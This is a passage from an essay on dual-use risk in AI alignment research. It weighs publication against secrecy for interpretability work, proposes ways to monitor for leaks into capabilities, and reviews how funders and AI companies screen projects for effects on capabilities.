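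Steiner reached a similar conclusion by comparing research to a tech tree. He argued that researchers who refuse all dual-use work will achieve almost nothing, while those who never reject a project for being dual-use will sometimes help unlock the wrong technology. He thought researchers should mainly avoid work whose results would be bad for other people to know. He allowed for exceptions, such as learning something unexpected halfway through. He also expected secrecy to become more attractive to organizations close to building superintelligent AI, but thought that for now secrets lose their value quickly.

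Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed about where interpretability research leads. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he called it some of the best research that many people can pursue step by step. But he expected that if the field made enough progress to matter, researchers would find serious capability improvements before they made AI safe. If so, they can't avoid the problem by choosing harmless projects, because the most valuable work becomes dangerous as it succeeds.

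Soares proposed a network of people from different organizations who would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. In 2023, he didn't think interpretability needed this yet, and he accepted that closing the field too early would slow its growth. He also thought it was much more important for capabilities researchers to stop publishing.

The disagreement depends partly on whether safety insights can be separated from capability insights. Casper and Steiner have the stronger case when researchers can choose between projects, and Soares does if all safety progress requires discoveries that also advance capabilities. A team could act on both views by avoiding risky work that has a substitute and preparing a private network for risky work that doesn't.

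Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a related objection, that researchers must advance some capabilities to study long-term safety problems. They answered that plenty of important and neglected problems don't require it, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce the capabilities they need. By late 2026 the rest of the field has produced a great many, which makes this answer more convincing than it was in 2022.

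### What secrecy costs

Hobbhahn and Chan give several reasons to publish. Alignment is probably hard enough that many people have to combine their work. Public papers bring in newcomers and help unknown researchers get jobs and grants. Researchers also check their findings more carefully when they know others will read them. A team that shares its work with only five trusted people loses most of these benefits.

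A commenter on Soares's post thought that people underestimate these drawbacks because they imagine interpretability as a search for one great insight. Much of it is software, which improves when thousands of users complain, fix faults and add features. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for widely used tools that let everyone inspect their models. That is an extreme trade, 200 times the speed-up estimated for the error-flagging method.

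Another commenter pointed out that secrecy could change who leads the field. If only worried researchers slow down or stop sharing, the fastest progress will come from people who share freely and believe that more capable systems will be aligned anyway. The team can't solve this alone, which is an argument for norms that apply to everyone.

Publication norms would have to be well designed. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one person guessed that norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. Another agreed that the effect could be substantial, but expected the proposed norms to slow interpretability too and thought the result would be harmful overall.

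Private sharing also needs people and institutions that researchers can trust. A contributor to the same post complained in 2023 that there was hardly any infrastructure for it, and suggested starting with honour-based confidentiality agreements. Guest and colleagues mention that the UK's AI safety institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had expressed some intention to help exchange sensitive findings. Guest and colleagues also say that selective sharing will often be the wrong choice, because it makes results harder to check and build on.

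Rival developers can share some results without losing much of their competitive edge. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call these "areas of mutual interest" in the 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and include some methods for verification, risk evaluation and risk management. They compare sharing such results to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information. Their test is whether sharing would make a developer lose its competitive edge, not whether it would advance AI capabilities. A finding that made every company 1% faster would give none of them an advantage but would still speed up AI progress.

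AI researchers cannot simply copy the rules for disclosing software flaws. Ding and colleagues recount that Shevlane and Dafoe warned against this in 2020, because whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the field. A company can often fix a software flaw after someone reports it, which makes the report much less dangerous. There is no equivalent fix for a training method that competitors have learned.

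### After publication

Before release, the team should write down what a leak would look like and by when it would expect to see one. For error flagging, it might look for:

- a developer's technical report that uses the flags to raise mathematics or coding scores;
- a product announcement that advertises the feature;
- a paper on network design that cites the explanation of how models recognize errors;
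- model launches that report scores on the team's test set;
- copies of the code with a new objective.

In known cases, developers took only months to report scores on a new benchmark but about two years to reuse a training technique. If the team checks only once, after six months, it will miss most of the uses it is looking for.

The forecast should be specific enough to score, unlike many predictions in X-Risk Sheets. For example, the team could give a 40% chance that at least one leading developer will report within two years that it has used the method to train reasoning.

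If the team sees a leak, it can't withdraw the method, but it could keep a planned follow-up private, withhold a larger dataset or drop a feature that mainly helps capabilities developers. It should also apply what it learned to its next estimate.

The team could include some of this assessment in the paper. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers on alignment routinely include a short assessment of dual-use risks. Its concern is whether a technique helps malicious or irresponsible people misuse AI, but a few more sentences could cover leaks into capabilities. The team can state the kind of use it expects and the rough size of the effect without giving instructions for achieving it.

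### What funders and AI companies ask for

A team that wants to publish has a reason to find the risk acceptable. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* describes how this motive can lead people who join an AI company to work on alignment to settle for a project just good enough to justify to their friends when they can't find one with a good ratio. According to the post, people who have many ideas and drop them easily are likely to do better than people committed to one big idea.

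Outside reviewers can help, and funders are well placed to require them. Guest and colleagues recommend that funders ask applicants to explain in detail why a project specifically reduces risk, then have critics look for faults in the explanation. They also suggest consulting independent experts, though some of their reviewers disagreed about which kinds of alignment work have the best ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress.

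The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund already tries to screen out grants that are too likely to do serious harm, and is particularly concerned about work that could significantly speed up AI progress. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, one grantmaker assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others can then add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. When leaks are rare but large, averaging can hide a serious danger that only one reviewer sees. If that reviewer gives a project −2 and four others give it +4, the average is 2.8, which could be enough for approval.

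The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* come closest to the formula's inputs. The foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, asks whether a project might contribute to more dangerous systems, whether the applicants manage that risk, and how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without its funding. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) adds that the foundation is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because such research can usually find other funding.

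These criteria can conflict. Funders like neglected projects because their money makes more difference there, but if nobody else would do the work for years, a leak also makes the result available years early. The rule about commercial value reduces this problem by excluding many of the results companies would adopt fastest. The Cooperative AI Foundation also says it wants skills that reliably benefit society to advance faster than skills that are equally useful for deception or threats.

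Other large programmes control risk mainly through their choice of topics. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical safety research. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, and those who advanced had to submit research plans, an organizational structure, a timeline and a budget. The description of that process doesn't mention effects on capabilities. One of the funder's favourite topics, practical uses of interpretability, included *capability elicitation* (getting a model to show everything it can do), which evaluators need for finding dangerous abilities but developers can also use to find profitable ones.

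In 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $5 million for research that helps people understand, predict and control risks from advanced AI "while enabling their trustworthy deployment". The release route is therefore one of the intended benefits. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the UK government's Alignment Project defines its scope by two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. A good choice of topic can exclude ordinary capabilities work, but RLHF and Constitutional AI would both have fitted the second question.

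AI companies have published much more detailed rules for releasing models than for publishing research. Anthropic considered leaks when it removed passages from METR's report on its research speed, but that decision covered only one document. OpenAI, by contrast, expected outside researchers who received its earlier Superalignment grants to publish their results or otherwise make them public. This is good for openness, but it means deciding how widely to publish before anyone has seen the results.
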